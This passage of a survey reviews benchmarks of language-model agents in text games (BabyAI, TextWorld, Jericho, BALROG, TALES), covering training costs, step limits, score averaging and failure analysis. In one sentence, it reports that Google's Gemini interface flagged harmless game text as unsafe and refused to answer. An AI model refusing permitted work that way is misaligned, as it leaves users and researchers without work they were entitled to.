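Limits differ between studies by more than a factor of ten in how generous they are. The BabyAI missions of Deußer and colleagues allow 64 or 128 steps where the bot needs between 5 and 16 on average. Cui and colleagues give every game 100 steps, which means very different things across their suite:

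| Part of the suite | Games | Mean walkthrough length | Limit divided by walkthrough length | Walkthrough's score at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld (cooking games) | 10 | 13.7 | 7.3 | 100 |
| TextWorldExpress, a faster version of TextWorld-style games | 16 | 33.1 | 3.0 | 100 |
| ALFWorld | 12 | 5.8 | 17.2 | 100 |
| ScienceWorld, school science tasks | 30 | 41.7 | 2.4 | 100 |
| Jericho, adventures written by people for people | 54 | 87.2 | 1.1 | 58.2 |

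Some Jericho games take 17 steps to solve and others more than 500, so following the stored walkthrough exactly earns only 58.2% of the points in 100 steps, compared with 95.8% in 500. The step limit affects models' scores about as much. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 24.9% after 100 steps and 66.9% after 500. Its share of the walkthrough's score rises from 43% to 70%, but the gap between them narrows only from 33 to 29 percentage points.

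Cui and colleagues do not divide Jericho scores by the walkthrough's score, because they want scores to stay comparable between step limits. The walkthrough's score at a given step is also only a lower bound on the highest score a player could have by then, since a player could collect the quickest points first.

The overall score also depends on how results are averaged. Cui and colleagues weight all 122 games equally, so Jericho's 54 games make up 44% of the total. An agent that scores 100 on every other game and 20 on Jericho would average 64.6, compared with 84 if the benchmark's five parts counted equally. Paglieri and colleagues give each of their six games equal weight, including BabyAI and NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game. They run up to 125 episodes of BabyAI but only five of NetHack, so one NetHack episode can count as much as 25 BabyAI episodes.

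The mix of tasks within a single world also affects the success rate. Jev's 20.8% on BabyAI-Text is the plain average over five types of mission with 50 episodes each. Success ranged from 50% for going to an object to 2% for putting one object next to another, so leaving out one type could have raised or lowered the average by several points.

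## Training studies and the amount of teaching agents need

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues built BabyAI to measure how much teaching an agent needs to master a task. They hoped that people would one day teach such agents directly, and they used the expert bot as a stand-in for the human teacher. Their results, and the first TextWorld results from the same year, are now dated because they come from programs much weaker than today's language models. They still give the clearest account of how much training it takes to learn these tasks from scratch.

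### Teaching a network from scratch

The 2018 BabyAI network has one part that processes the tiles in view, another that processes the mission sentence, and a recurrent layer that carries information from each step to the next. In imitation learning, the network learns to predict the bot's next action. A million demonstrations per level were enough for 99% success on most levels, but the network reached only 77% on BossLevel.

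To find the smallest number of demonstrations sufficient for 99% success, the team first trained three networks on a million demonstrations each and measured the average number of training steps they needed to reach that rate. They then trained one network on each of a series of smaller sets, each about 15% larger than the last, for up to twice that average. They fitted a smooth curve with error bars (a Gaussian process) to the best success rates, leaving out those below 95%. The curve gives a range that contains, with 99% probability, the number of demonstrations at which success reaches 99%.

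For reinforcement learning, ten agents were trained per level, and the episodes were counted until the success rate passed 99%. The table gives both counts in thousands. The last column is the ratio of the midpoints of the two ranges.

| Level | Bot demonstrations | Reinforcement-learning episodes | Episodes per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey (a red ball among grey boxes) | 8.4–12.4 | 15.9–17.4 | 1.6 |
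| GoToRedBall (a red ball among any objects) | 50–62 | 261–334 | 5 |
| GoToLocal | 149–193 | 903–1,114 | 6 |
| PickupLoc (an object that the sentence may describe by location) | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 | 7 |
| PutNextLocal | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 | 9 |
| GoTo | 341–409 | 816–1,964 | 4 |

A GoToLocal mission takes the bot about five actions, yet the network needed at least 149,000 demonstrations to learn the task. A person giving one demonstration every ten seconds without a break would need more than 400 hours to supply them. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that sample efficiency would have to improve at least a thousandfold before people could do the teaching.

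Reinforcement learning takes more training because it gives the agent less information. A demonstration shows the right action at every step, while an episode gives only a single reward at the end, which is zero whenever the agent fails.

### Making the teaching cheaper

The same team tried three ways to reduce the number of demonstrations needed. One was to train the network on an easier level first. After training on GoToLocal, the network needed 183,000 to 216,000 demonstrations to solve GoTo, about half as many as without that training, and 71,000 to 89,000 to solve PickupLoc, about a third as many. The PickupLoc figure can't include the demonstrations used for GoToLocal, which takes at least 149,000 on its own. Adding those demonstrations to the GoTo figure nearly cancels the reduction.

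The choice of easier level also mattered. Training first on GoToObjMaze, where the agent can ignore the instruction, raised the number of demonstrations needed to learn GoTo to between 444,000 and 602,000. The network may have learned to ignore instructions and then had to unlearn this.

Another method, interactive teaching, started the network with 1,024 demonstrations, and the bot then added demonstrations only for missions the network had failed. Each addition enlarged the set by about 19%, after which the team trained a new network from scratch. The number of demonstrations needed for GoToRedBallGrey fell from around 10,000 to under 2,000, and the number for GoToLocal fell to between 93,000 and 107,000.

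The third method used demonstrations from an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which reduced the number needed for GoToLocal to between 74,000 and 82,000. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues suggest that this agent was easier to copy because it had the same network design as the learner. But training the teacher agent took about a million episodes.

### BabyAI 1.1

Redesigning the network led to larger reductions in the teaching agents needed. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) removed pooling, a step that blurs fine detail in the view, and added shortcut connections between layers. It also replaced the three numbers describing each tile with learned vectors, so the network no longer had to treat "key" and "ball" as larger and smaller quantities.

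With 10,000 demonstrations, the new network raised success on GoTo from 70.4% to 96.1%. With 50,000, it reached 99.8% on GoToLocal, where the old network had reached 95.3%. On PutNextLocal with only 5,000 demonstrations, however, it did worse than the old network (12.5% against 22.3%).

Hui and colleagues also checked the 2018 figures in this follow-up by retraining the old network ten times per setting. Their results agreed with most of the old demonstration counts, but the reinforcement-learning counts were higher, with GoToLocal taking 1.31 million episodes on average, above the 2018 range. They replaced the curve-fitting method with success rates at fixed numbers of demonstrations, because a confident estimate from curve fitting would have taken too many training runs.

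With a million demonstrations per level, the new network raised the success rate on BossLevel from 77% to 90.4%. On GoToImpUnlock, where the agent has to guess that it needs a key, the rate fell from 87.2% to 84.0%. These are single training runs tested on 512 missions, so the 3.2-point drop is within the noise of the test, but the 13.4-point gain is not. The new network reached at least 99.6% on fifteen of the nineteen levels. The four that stayed below 99% require a sequence of instructions or an unprompted search for a key, so by 2020 the remaining difficulty was almost entirely in those two skills.

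### The first TextWorld agents

In their original paper, Côté and colleagues tested two existing programs, BYU and Golovin, rather than training agents. Both programs had entered a text-adventure competition and used knowledge acquired beforehand. Golovin, for example, picks out keywords with a language model trained on fantasy books and matches them to commands from published game solutions.

Neither program won any of the 50 games written by people, with 1,000 steps for each game, and both scored zero on many. A third baseline chose commands at random from a fixed list of eleven, such as *north* and *take all*. It did fairly well on *Detective*, which a player can solve mostly by walking around.

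On Treasure Hunter, an agent earned 1 for the right object, −1 for the wrong one and 0 if it ran out of its 1,000 steps. The random player in this test chose from the list of admissible commands, which the other two did not have. The table gives the average score over 100 games, with the average number of steps in brackets:

| Level | Random choice | BYU | Golovin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 (10) | 0.75 (85) | 0.78 (18) |
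| 5 | −0.16 (19) | −0.33 (989) | −0.35 (136) |
| 20 | 0.21 (75) | 0.02 (962) | 0.04 (908) |
| 30 | 0.26 (108) | 0.04 (927) | 0.04 (919) |

At level 30, the random player averaged 108 steps, so it ran out of time in at most about a tenth of its games. Its score of 0.26 therefore means that it picked up the right object in roughly 60% of its games, with no plan or memory. The two programs mostly used up their steps, probably in large part because they had trouble finding commands that worked. At this level, a list of valid commands and a generous step limit helped more than the programs' knowledge did.

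Yuan and colleagues trained agents on Coin Collector with deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each possible command and the agent usually picks the command with the highest estimate. The coin is the only reward, and an agent that wanders at random rarely finds it, so they added a bonus of 1 for each room the agent had not yet seen in the current episode. Without a bonus, the agents failed to learn even fairly simple games.

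The agents trained on up to 500 mazes with a best path of ten steps. They then played ten new mazes at each of several lengths, up to 30 steps, with the bonus switched off. When the mazes had no dead ends, agents trained on 500 games solved the 30-step ones almost perfectly. In the hard mode, where every room on the path has two dead ends, all the agents learned their 500 training games, but their results on new games differed. The best agent, which remembered only its own previous command, was near perfect on the new games.

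Yuan and colleagues looked at pairs of consecutive commands to find out how the agent managed this. Apart from backing out of dead ends, it always tried the exits in anti-clockwise order, so it had learned the mirror image of the clockwise rule. Checking a dead end takes two steps, so an agent exploring this way needs at most about 150 steps in a 30-step maze, well within the test limit of 200.

### Starting from a language model

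Carta and colleagues measured how much a language model's prior knowledge, such as what a key is for, shortens training in BabyAI-Text. They used Flan-T5, a 780-million-parameter model, which chose among the game's six commands according to the probability it gave each one. The reinforcement-learning method PPO then raised the probability of actions that led to reward. The missions took place in one room with eight irrelevant objects and included fetching, placing, unlocking and following two-part instructions.

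Averaged over four runs, the model reached 80% success after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. After 1.5 million steps, the same network without the pretrained weights was still below 20%, as was DRRN, a small network common in research on text games. The original BabyAI agent, which gets the grid as numbers, had almost reached 40%. The comparison with the version without pretrained weights is the most informative, because it suggests that the model's advantage came from the language model's training on text.

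Adding useless commands such as *sleep* and *think* slowed the other agents' learning but not the pretrained model's. Increasing the number of irrelevant objects from 4 to 16 cut the pretrained model's learning score by 14%, compared with 38% for the original BabyAI agent.

One result from Carta and colleagues seems to reverse the 2018 ranking of teaching methods, but it is thin evidence that reinforcement learning teaches more than imitation. After 400,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the task of going to an object, their model succeeded in 82% of missions, while a copy that imitated 400,000 steps of the bot's play reached 73%. But the retrained 2018 network reached 95.3% on GoToLocal, a very similar task, from 50,000 demonstrations, or about 250,000 steps. That network receives numbers rather than sentences, but the gap still suggests that Carta and colleagues' imitation run was weak.

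### Reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

Later studies apply the same approach to larger models. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on BabyAI and four other kinds of task without demonstrations. On a web-search task, they had noticed that agents with a long step limit learned quickly before their performance collapsed, while agents with a short limit levelled off early. So they started with a short limit and lengthened it in stages.

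The trained model reached 96.67% on BabyAI, against 94.44% for OpenAI's o3 and 86.67% for GPT-4o, neither of which the researchers had trained on the task. These percentages match whole numbers of successes in 90 missions, so the lead over o3 is 87 successes to 85. The same model with a fixed step limit scored 92.22%, or 83 successes. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but the result shows that a small model can learn these BabyAI missions almost completely from reward alone.

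Xi and colleagues found larger gains from training in worlds with clear rules than on realistic websites. Training raised the model's score from 1.5 to 50.5 on school science tasks, and from about 10% to 26% on web navigation. They attribute the difference to feedback, since an agent can more easily learn by trial which actions work when the rules are clear. Fast learning in BabyAI is therefore a poor guide to how fast the same model would learn elsewhere.

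Other recent work mixes copying with practice, on a far smaller scale than in 2018. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives models between 0 and 100 solved TextWorld games to copy. In another experiment, the game engine gives a reward at every step, which is also a form of teaching because the agent learns at once whether a command helped. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) trains models on BabyAI by replaying the opening of a teacher's solution and letting the model continue from there.

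### A language model with a search

The agents described so far pick each action directly. In *PriorZero*, Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) built one that looks ahead explicitly. Its core is a world model, a small network that learns from play to predict where each action leads, what reward it brings and how promising the result is. Before every move, the agent runs a tree search, simulating sequences of actions in the world model and spending more simulations on the promising ones. It then favours the first move it has explored most.

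The language model, again Qwen2.5-7B on BabyAI, contributes only to the first step of this search. The system averages its preferences with those of the world model:

$$P(a) = 0.5\,\pi_{\text{WM}}(a) + 0.5\,\pi_{\text{LLM}}(a)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{WM}}(a)$ and $\pi_{\text{LLM}}(a)$ are the probabilities that the world model and the language model assign to action $a$. Deeper in the search, the language model has no text to evaluate because the simulated states are only lists of numbers.

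In *Detective*, for example, the agent had been walking back and forth between a hallway and a closet. The world model still gave a 59% probability to going north, into the closet, and 24% to going west. The language model gave 2% to north and 95% to west. Averaging the two gives about 31% for north and 60% for west, so the search explored west first.

Training alternates between the world model and the language model, starting with the world model. The language model is then trained to be more likely to choose an action if that action led to a better outcome than the world model had estimated.

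On 18 BabyAI levels, PriorZero reached an average reward of 0.82, and the same system without the language model reached 0.79. Since a success earns at most 1, the success rates must be at least that high. Each system trained on all 18 levels together for about 100,000 steps, while the 2018 agent needed around a million episodes for GoToLocal alone. Much of this difference comes from the interface. The agent chooses from ready-made actions such as *go to red ball 1* and the software finds the route, so a single choice can replace several turns and moves.

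The size of the gain from the language model is unclear because the published numbers don't quite fit together. On SynthLoc, a level whose missions can describe objects by location, PriorZero scored 0.96 and the version without the language model scored 0. That level alone would add 0.05 to an average over 18 levels, but the reported averages differ by only 0.03, even though Xiong and colleagues report gains on several other levels too. The level scores come from two training runs and the average from three, which may explain part of the mismatch. Every version earned rewards near zero on GoToImpUnlock.

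### New missions, new tasks and habits

Success on new missions from the same generator shows that an agent has not merely memorised its lessons, but changing the task itself is a harder test. When Carta and colleagues replaced the objects in their missions with unfamiliar nouns, the trained model did as well as before, and invented words such as *faze dax* reduced its success by 13%. But when they renamed the commands, so that *go forward* became *move ahead*, success fell by 87%, to 12%. In French it fell to 2%, below the 30% that random actions achieve. On "pick up A, then pick up B", a new combination of familiar parts, the model succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 5% for random actions. It had never mastered two-part instructions, which was not apparent from its training average of 90%.

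Agents that learn from recorded play show a similar pattern. *DAIL* (2025) tests several such methods on BabyAI tasks outside the training distribution. Its own method succeeds in 99.0% of missions to open a door and 91.3% of missions to go to an object, but only 49.1% of missions to put one object next to another. Plain imitation succeeds in 27.4% of missions of that last type.

Training can also narrow what a model tries. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) compares a model's success rate on one attempt with its chance of succeeding at least once in eight. On three puzzles unfamiliar to the model, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, reinforcement learning slightly raised the single-attempt rate but lowered the eight-attempt rate. In ALFWorld, the eight-attempt rate rose strongly. The two rates can move in opposite directions if the model settles into fixed behaviour.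 For example, a model that solves every puzzle 20% of the time, independently on each attempt, has an 83% chance of at least one success in eight, but if training leaves it always solving a quarter of the puzzles and never the rest, it scores 25% on both measures.

None of these tests settles whether a trained agent plans. PriorZero seems to offer the best evidence, since Xiong and colleagues could switch its search off. Without search, its language model scored about zero on five levels where the full system reached at least 0.90, and they conclude that these levels need lookahead. However, Xi and colleagues trained a model without search, also starting from Qwen2.5-7B, that completed 100% of missions on one of those levels, ActionObjDoor, and 80% on two others. A policy that picks one action at a time is evidently enough on these three levels. It may plan internally, or it may have learned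 a rule that happens to fit these levels, as the Coin Collector agent did, and the success rate would be the same either way.

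## Benchmark scores and recorded play of language models

Most tests of language-model agents use a general-purpose model with no training on the game, so its score depends on what it learned from text about keys, doors and kitchens, and on how well it applies that knowledge over many steps. The first broad set of these zero-shot scores for both BabyAI and TextWorld dates from November 2024. Models have improved so much since then that the early scores now serve mainly as a baseline. The researchers who published them also described how the models played, and some of the same patterns still appear in recordings from 2026.

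### BALROG in 2024

Paglieri and colleagues built BALROG to cover tasks that take from about ten steps to tens of thousands. Besides BabyAI, TextWorld and NetHack, the benchmark includes Crafter, a Minecraft-style survival game; Baba Is AI, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing word blocks; and MiniHack, a set of short quests and puzzles run on the NetHack engine.

At the start of an episode, the model receives the rules and a list of commands with short explanations. At each later step it sees up to 16 past observations along with its own commands, and it must reply with the next command without writing out any reasoning. If the reply is not a valid command, the model gets an error message, the program carries out a default action, such as doing nothing or moving north, and the game continues.

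The five BabyAI tasks, as documentation on Mintlify lists them, are going to an object, picking one up, opening a door, putting one object next to another, and picking up an object and then going somewhere. The three TextWorld games are Treasure Hunter, the cooking game and Coin Collector. These are the text-only scores of five of the twelve models, in per cent:

| Model | BabyAI | TextWorld | Crafter | Baba Is AI | MiniHack | NetHack | Average |
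|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0 | 42.1 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 15.0 | under 1 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 39.3 | 33.1 | 33.7 | 10.0 | under 1 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.2 | 15.0 | 31.2 | 40.0 | 7.5 | under 1 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.4 | 0 | 30.2 | 32.0 | 5.0 | under 1 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.0 | 3.3 | 12.7 | 10.8 | 5.0 | 0 | 6.7 |

The top average of 32.6% combines a game that the models mostly won with one in which they made almost no progress. The top two models are effectively tied, since the standard errors of their averages are 1.9 and 1.5 points. They are also tied on TextWorld, although GPT-4o leads according to the paper's text and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is slightly ahead in its table.

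Paglieri and colleagues entered 0 for Gemini on TextWorld because they could not complete a full round. Google's interface often flagged the game text as unsafe and refused to answer, so the score does not measure how well Gemini plays. Without TextWorld, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average would be 25.2% instead of 21.0%.

The paper does not break the BabyAI score down by task, and its only result for a single TextWorld game is that GPT-4o solved Coin Collector once in 20 attempts. Each attempt scores either 0 or 100, so GPT-4o scored 5% on that game and, given its 39.3% average over all three games, about 56% on average on the other two. Hidden information alone probably does not explain the 19 failures. If the rooms off the path are single dead ends, a player who tries each exit once finishes the maze well within the 80 steps that the prompt allowed.

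Paglieri and colleagues list long-term planning as a skill tested by Baba Is AI, MiniHack and NetHack, but not by BabyAI or TextWorld. They list navigation and exploration for both of the latter games, and resource management for TextWorld. They estimate that a person needs minutes to master TextWorld and seconds to master BabyAI, yet the best model of 2024 failed more than a fifth of BabyAI's missions.

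Adding images to the prompt did not reliably improve scores. With a picture of the current grid included, GPT-4o's BabyAI score fell from 77.6% to 62.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 68.0% to 82.0%.

### Newer models on the same games

Paglieri and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard for BALROG. *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents keep notes, reproduces leaderboard entries for the three games with the longest episodes. Gemini 3 Pro leads those entries with 57.3% on Crafter, 40.0% on MiniHack and 6.8% on NetHack. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 49.5%, 27.5% and 2.0%. The best text-only scores in the 2024 BALROG paper were 33.1%, 15.0% and 1.6%. The NetHack figures come from only five episodes per model, so Gemini 3 Pro's 6.8% has a standard error of 3.2 points.

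On BabyAI, the models have little room left to improve. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), a paper on agents that learn reusable skills in the form of programs, evaluates only one of BALROG's five BabyAI tasks. Its baseline, a ReAct agent that writes out some reasoning before each action, already did so well on the other four that they could not show any gain from learning skills. In the remaining task, the agent has to pick up an object and then go to a goal. Following a sequence of instructions was also one of the two hardest things for the networks trained from scratch.

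Results were similar on a different selection of BabyAI missions, but some of the scores for individual tasks appear to come from very few missions. Xi and colleagues tested models they had not trained as well as their own, and reported scores for six kinds of mission. The percentages fit 55 missions of going to an object, 15 of picking one up and five of each other kind. On finding an object, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% and GPT-4o scored 80%, a difference of two missions. Going to an object makes up 61% of the missions, so it largely determines the overall scores of GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models, which were 86% to 88%.

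Models that act without reasoning still do badly on some of these tasks. In 2026, Deußer and colleagues tested three such models: Jev, a commercial model that chooses among the options it receives instead of producing text, and the open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. For the two open-weight models, they switched reasoning off and took the option with the highest probability. Jev won 42% of 90 TextWorld games and Qwen won 51%. On ALFWorld chores in unfamiliar rooms, Jev scored 35% and Qwen 54.5%. Jev completed only 21% of BabyAI-Text missions, and Qwen had the same failures.

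The same study included FrozenLake, a small grid that a player crosses while avoiding holes in the ice. Jev almost never moved away from the goal to get around a hole. It chose well when the best action also looked best immediately, as in Blackjack, where it chose optimally in 90% of decisions. BabyAI missions also require steps that look worse at first when a key or an open door lies away from the goal.

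### TALES: easy worlds solved, human-written ones not

The December 2026 version of TALES reports scores for 76 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Cui and colleagues ran nearly all of these configurations five times on each of the 122 games, with 100 steps per game, and published 47,022 recorded attempts.

The three-sentence prompt sets the goal of finishing the game with the highest score, asks for a single short phrase as a command, and suggests typing *help* when stuck. It has none of the rules and tips in BALROG's prompts. The game receives the model's reply exactly as written, although several recent Claude models send their commands through a tool because they otherwise tend to keep writing and invent the rest of the game.

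This selection, on the suite's scale from 0 to 100, spans the range:

| Model | All 122 games | Jericho | TextWorld | ALFWorld | TextWorldExpress | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (one run per game) | 64.2 | 22.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.9 | 22.2 | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3 | 16.9 | 100 | 100 | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.9 | 6.8 | 95.3 | 83.3 | 92.6 | 76.1 |
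| GPT-4o | 40.6 | 5.6 | 83.6 | 56.7 | 80.6 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.8 | 4.5 | 69.6 | 15.0 | 77.2 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.8 | 1.8 | 56.5 | 0 | 73.6 | 27.2 |
| Stored walkthrough | 81.5 | 58.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The best models already have full marks on TextWorld and ALFWorld. Even among weaker models, differences in TextWorld scores come mostly from one game. The TextWorld test consists of ten cooking games of increasing difficulty, and 24 of the 26 highest-ranked configurations have full marks on the first nine. Their scores on the tenth range from 14.5 to 100. Qwen3.5-122B, for example, averages 91.5 because it finished nine games and earned about a seventh of the points in the last one.

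GPT-4o scored 83.6 on TextWorld in TALES but only 39.3 in BALROG, even though BALROG gave it the rules and a list of commands. Most of the difference comes from the choice of games. BALROG uses only hard settings, including a 40-room Coin Collector maze, while TALES starts with cooking games that take a few steps. A TextWorld score is therefore hard to interpret without the game type and level.

ALFWorld separates weaker models from stronger ones much more sharply than TextWorld does, although its walkthroughs are less than half as long. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.8 on TextWorld and 28.3 on ALFWorld, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 94.9 and 26.7. One likely reason is that TextWorld gives points for partial progress, explains why a command failed and accepts near-misses in wording, while ALFWorld does none of these. An agent in ALFWorld can know where an object belongs and still fail because it never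 finds the right phrase.

TextWorldExpress mostly tests whether an agent can follow instructions, rather than whether it can explore. Nine of its 16 games are versions of *Simon Says*, which Cui and colleagues added as an entry test. In the basic version, the agent repeats the action named at each turn. In the memory version, it gets the whole list at the start and must carry it out in order. A wrong action restarts the game. The average score on these games correlates at 0.79 with the score on the whole suite, so following a list over many turns goes along with playing well. Cui and colleagues advise anyone whose model fails *Simon Says* not to spend money on the other games.

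The 54 Jericho games, written for human players, are far from solved in 100 steps. GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 20.0. Cui and colleagues ran these two models only on Jericho, so neither has an overall score. The differences among the leaders are small compared with the variation between runs. Claude Opus 5's Jericho scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 points between runs, so its 22.2 is no different in practice from the 22.8 that Claude Fable 5 scored in a single run.

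The step limit accounts for much of the shortfall, but seven of the 54 games can be completed in 50 steps or fewer, and even the best models do not complete these reliably.

### Runs of 500 steps

To see what the strongest models could do with more time, Cui and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 for 500 steps in each Jericho game, with five runs per game at the highest reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra scored 66.9 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.0, both far below the walkthrough's 95.8.

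More steps alone would not close that gap. In 29 of the 54 games, none of GPT-6 Astra's runs reached the maximum score, although the walkthrough reaches it within 500 steps in 21 of the 29. Cui and colleagues attribute 76% of the model's distance from the walkthrough to these games. The corresponding figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is 74%. Most of the remaining shortfall therefore comes from specific games that each model cannot finish, rather than from small losses across all games.

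GPT-6 Astra must also have completed at least one game in which the stored walkthrough does not reach the maximum score within 500 steps. There are nine such games, and at most eight of them can be among the 29 that the model never completed.

An earlier experiment tested whether the 100-step limit understated the ability of other models as well. Cui and colleagues gave seven models 300 steps, with one run per game. Some of the strongest models gained up to 16.4 points on Jericho, while scores on games from the other four parts of the suite changed little. How a model played those easier games predicted how much it would gain, and the best predictor had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the gains. Models that often repeated failed commands tended to gain less (a correlation of −0.82). The researchers tried several predictors on only seven models, so the 0.93 is probably somewhat too high.

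*TextQuests* (2025), another benchmark of classic text adventures, also gives the model a long and growing record of its own play and no outside tools. In the July 2025 results, Grok 4 made 31.2% progress without clues and 61.4% with them, which suggests that it could carry out many steps it could not have discovered alone. The benchmark also tracks how much text a model produces while it reasons. The *TextQuests* post on Hugging Face argues that a good agent should spend little reasoning on routine exploratory moves and save it for the hard ones. The Grok 4 scores predate models such as GPT-6 Astra by more than a year, so they do not show what current models can do.

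### Mistakes that a program can count

Final scores do not show why an agent lost, so TALES includes two programs that search the recordings for failures of rule learning and situated awareness. Rule learning means working out from feedback which commands the game accepts and what they do, and situated awareness means keeping track of the current state. Cui and colleagues distinguish these skills from a third, strategic action, which means choosing commands that lead towards the goal before the steps run out.

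The detector for rule learning looks for an agent that keeps typing a command the game has rejected. It first searches a recording for commands that the agent keeps repeating despite getting the same kind of error message each time, then for loops in which the agent repeats the same commands in the same order. Only exact repeats count. If the game can't parse *use knife on carrot* and the agent tries *cut carrot with knife*, the detector ignores it, because the agent may be sensibly searching for the right wording.

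The detector for situated awareness needs the game engine's complete record of the world. It replays the agent's commands, and at each turn it extracts where the agent is, what it carries, where every object is and which rooms it has visited. It then checks each object that the agent tries to use. Suppose that the agent types *take apple*:

- If the game contains no apple and no earlier text mentioned one, the agent has invented it.
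- If an earlier text mentioned an apple but it no longer exists, for example because the agent ate it, the agent is acting on an outdated picture of the world.
- If the apple is still in the kitchen and the agent has walked into the garden without it, the agent has lost track of what is within reach.

The ten highest-ranked models average between 4.4 and 9.5 such failures per game, against a median of 32 over all configurations. The ranking by failures closely follows the ranking by score, with a correlation of 0.87, partly because winning ends the game early. An agent that wins a cooking game in 20 steps has 80 fewer steps in which to make mistakes than one that runs out of time.

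Jericho allows a fairer comparison because almost every run lasts the full 100 steps. On its games, the ten leading models average 7.7 to 11.6 failures. GPT-6 Astra has 7.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 has 8.2. GPT-6 Astra makes the fewest detected mistakes and scores highest, but the differences are modest, and even the best models make several elementary errors in every hundred moves.

A low failure count does not prove good play. Llama 4 Maverick averages 11.6 failures per game over the whole suite, fewer than GPT-4.1, but it scores 15.5 against GPT-4.1's 49.9. An agent can avoid both detectors by trying something new and useless at every step. A single step can also add more than one failure, since the weakest configuration averages 152.9 failures in games that last at most 100 steps.

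Failures of strategy are the most interesting ones for a study of planning, but Cui and colleagues did not find a way to detect them automatically. A step that brings the agent no closer to the goal may be a strategic failure, or it may be exploration that the agent needs in an unfamiliar place. Walking into a dead end, for example, is good exploration unless the player already knows the map. A language model may know a published game from its training data, and nobody can look up how much it remembers, so it is hard to tell whether such a step was a mistake.

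Newly generated mazes avoid some of this difficulty because they cannot have appeared in a model's training data. The agent can learn the layout only from the text it sees in that episode, so returning to a room with nothing left to find wastes moves.

### Loops, late progress and reasoning

For the human-written games, Cui and colleagues compared the play of two groups of five models. One group consists of models that answered directly, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other consists of reasoning models, which work through the problem at length before they give a command, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each group played all 54 Jericho games five times, which makes 1,350 recordings per group:

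| Measure on Jericho, 100 steps | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 10.0 | 16.2 |
| Runs that completed the game | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Runs that ran out of steps | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Commands that drew an error message | 9.7% | 6.9% |
| Runs with a repeated pattern of commands | 52.4% | 51.2% |
| Runs that gained points in the last 25 steps | 19.5% | 33.6% |
| New observations in the last quarter | 37.9% | 52.8% |
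| First-time commands that led to a new state | 65.8% | 76.5% |

Models with and without reasoning differ most clearly late in the game. Those without it tend to stop trying new things. In *Zork I*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 40 points by step 71 and spent the last 30 steps revisiting places and retrying actions that had failed. The reasoning models kept finding new text and scored more often near the end, although two thirds of their runs still gained no points in the last 25 steps.

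Reasoning made almost no difference to how often runs contained loops. In about half of the runs in each group, the model goes through the same pattern of commands twice in a row at some point. The measure is fairly strict, since one short repeat in 100 steps is enough to count. Still, Cui and colleagues conclude that models often recognise that a command has failed without drawing a wider lesson, such as that they should give up the plan it belonged to.

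Reasoning may not cause the differences in the table. No model is in both groups, and the reasoning models are mostly newer and stronger in other ways. Comparisons within a single model show much smaller effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 13.0 on Jericho without reasoning and 12.5 with up to 1,024 tokens (word pieces) of it. With reasoning, it made fewer detectable mistakes, 11.2 per game over the whole suite instead of 15.7. OpenAI's o3 scored 14.2, 15.7 and 16.1 at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. These tests don't show whether a much larger amount of reasoning would help an otherwise identical model more.

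Strong models can also win the easier games with direct answers, so TextWorld does not inherently require explicit reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning won all ten TextWorld cooking games in every run, while Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning won only half of the games that Deußer and colleagues gave it. The two models played different games, so these results can't isolate the effect of model size.

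### The 2024 observations two years later

Paglieri and colleagues also read through BALROG's recordings in 2024 and described the failures they saw, without counting how often they occurred. One was unsystematic exploration. In Coin Collector, models wandered aimlessly, returning to rooms they had already seen and missing whole parts of the house. A good player would explore depth-first, following one branch to its end, backing up to the last junction with an untried exit and keeping track of visited rooms.

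The strongest models no longer have this problem in simple games. Claude Fable 5 got a perfect score on TextWorldExpress, which includes a Coin Collector game. Models that act without reasoning still have the problem, and Qwen3.8-27B lost nearly all of its Coin Collector mazes with randomly placed dead ends. In harder games such as Jericho's, even the strongest models circle through old rooms late in a run, much as GPT-4o did in the maze.

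Paglieri and colleagues also noted that models in BabyAI had significant trouble placing one object next to another. In 2026, the ReAct agent in *Better, Faster, Stronger* had no room left to improve on that task, but Jev completed 2% of such missions. The task takes several small judgements in a row, because the agent has to stand so that the tile in front of it is both free and next to the target object. A model that reasons in writing can work out that position first, while a model that picks one action at a time has to do so implicitly.

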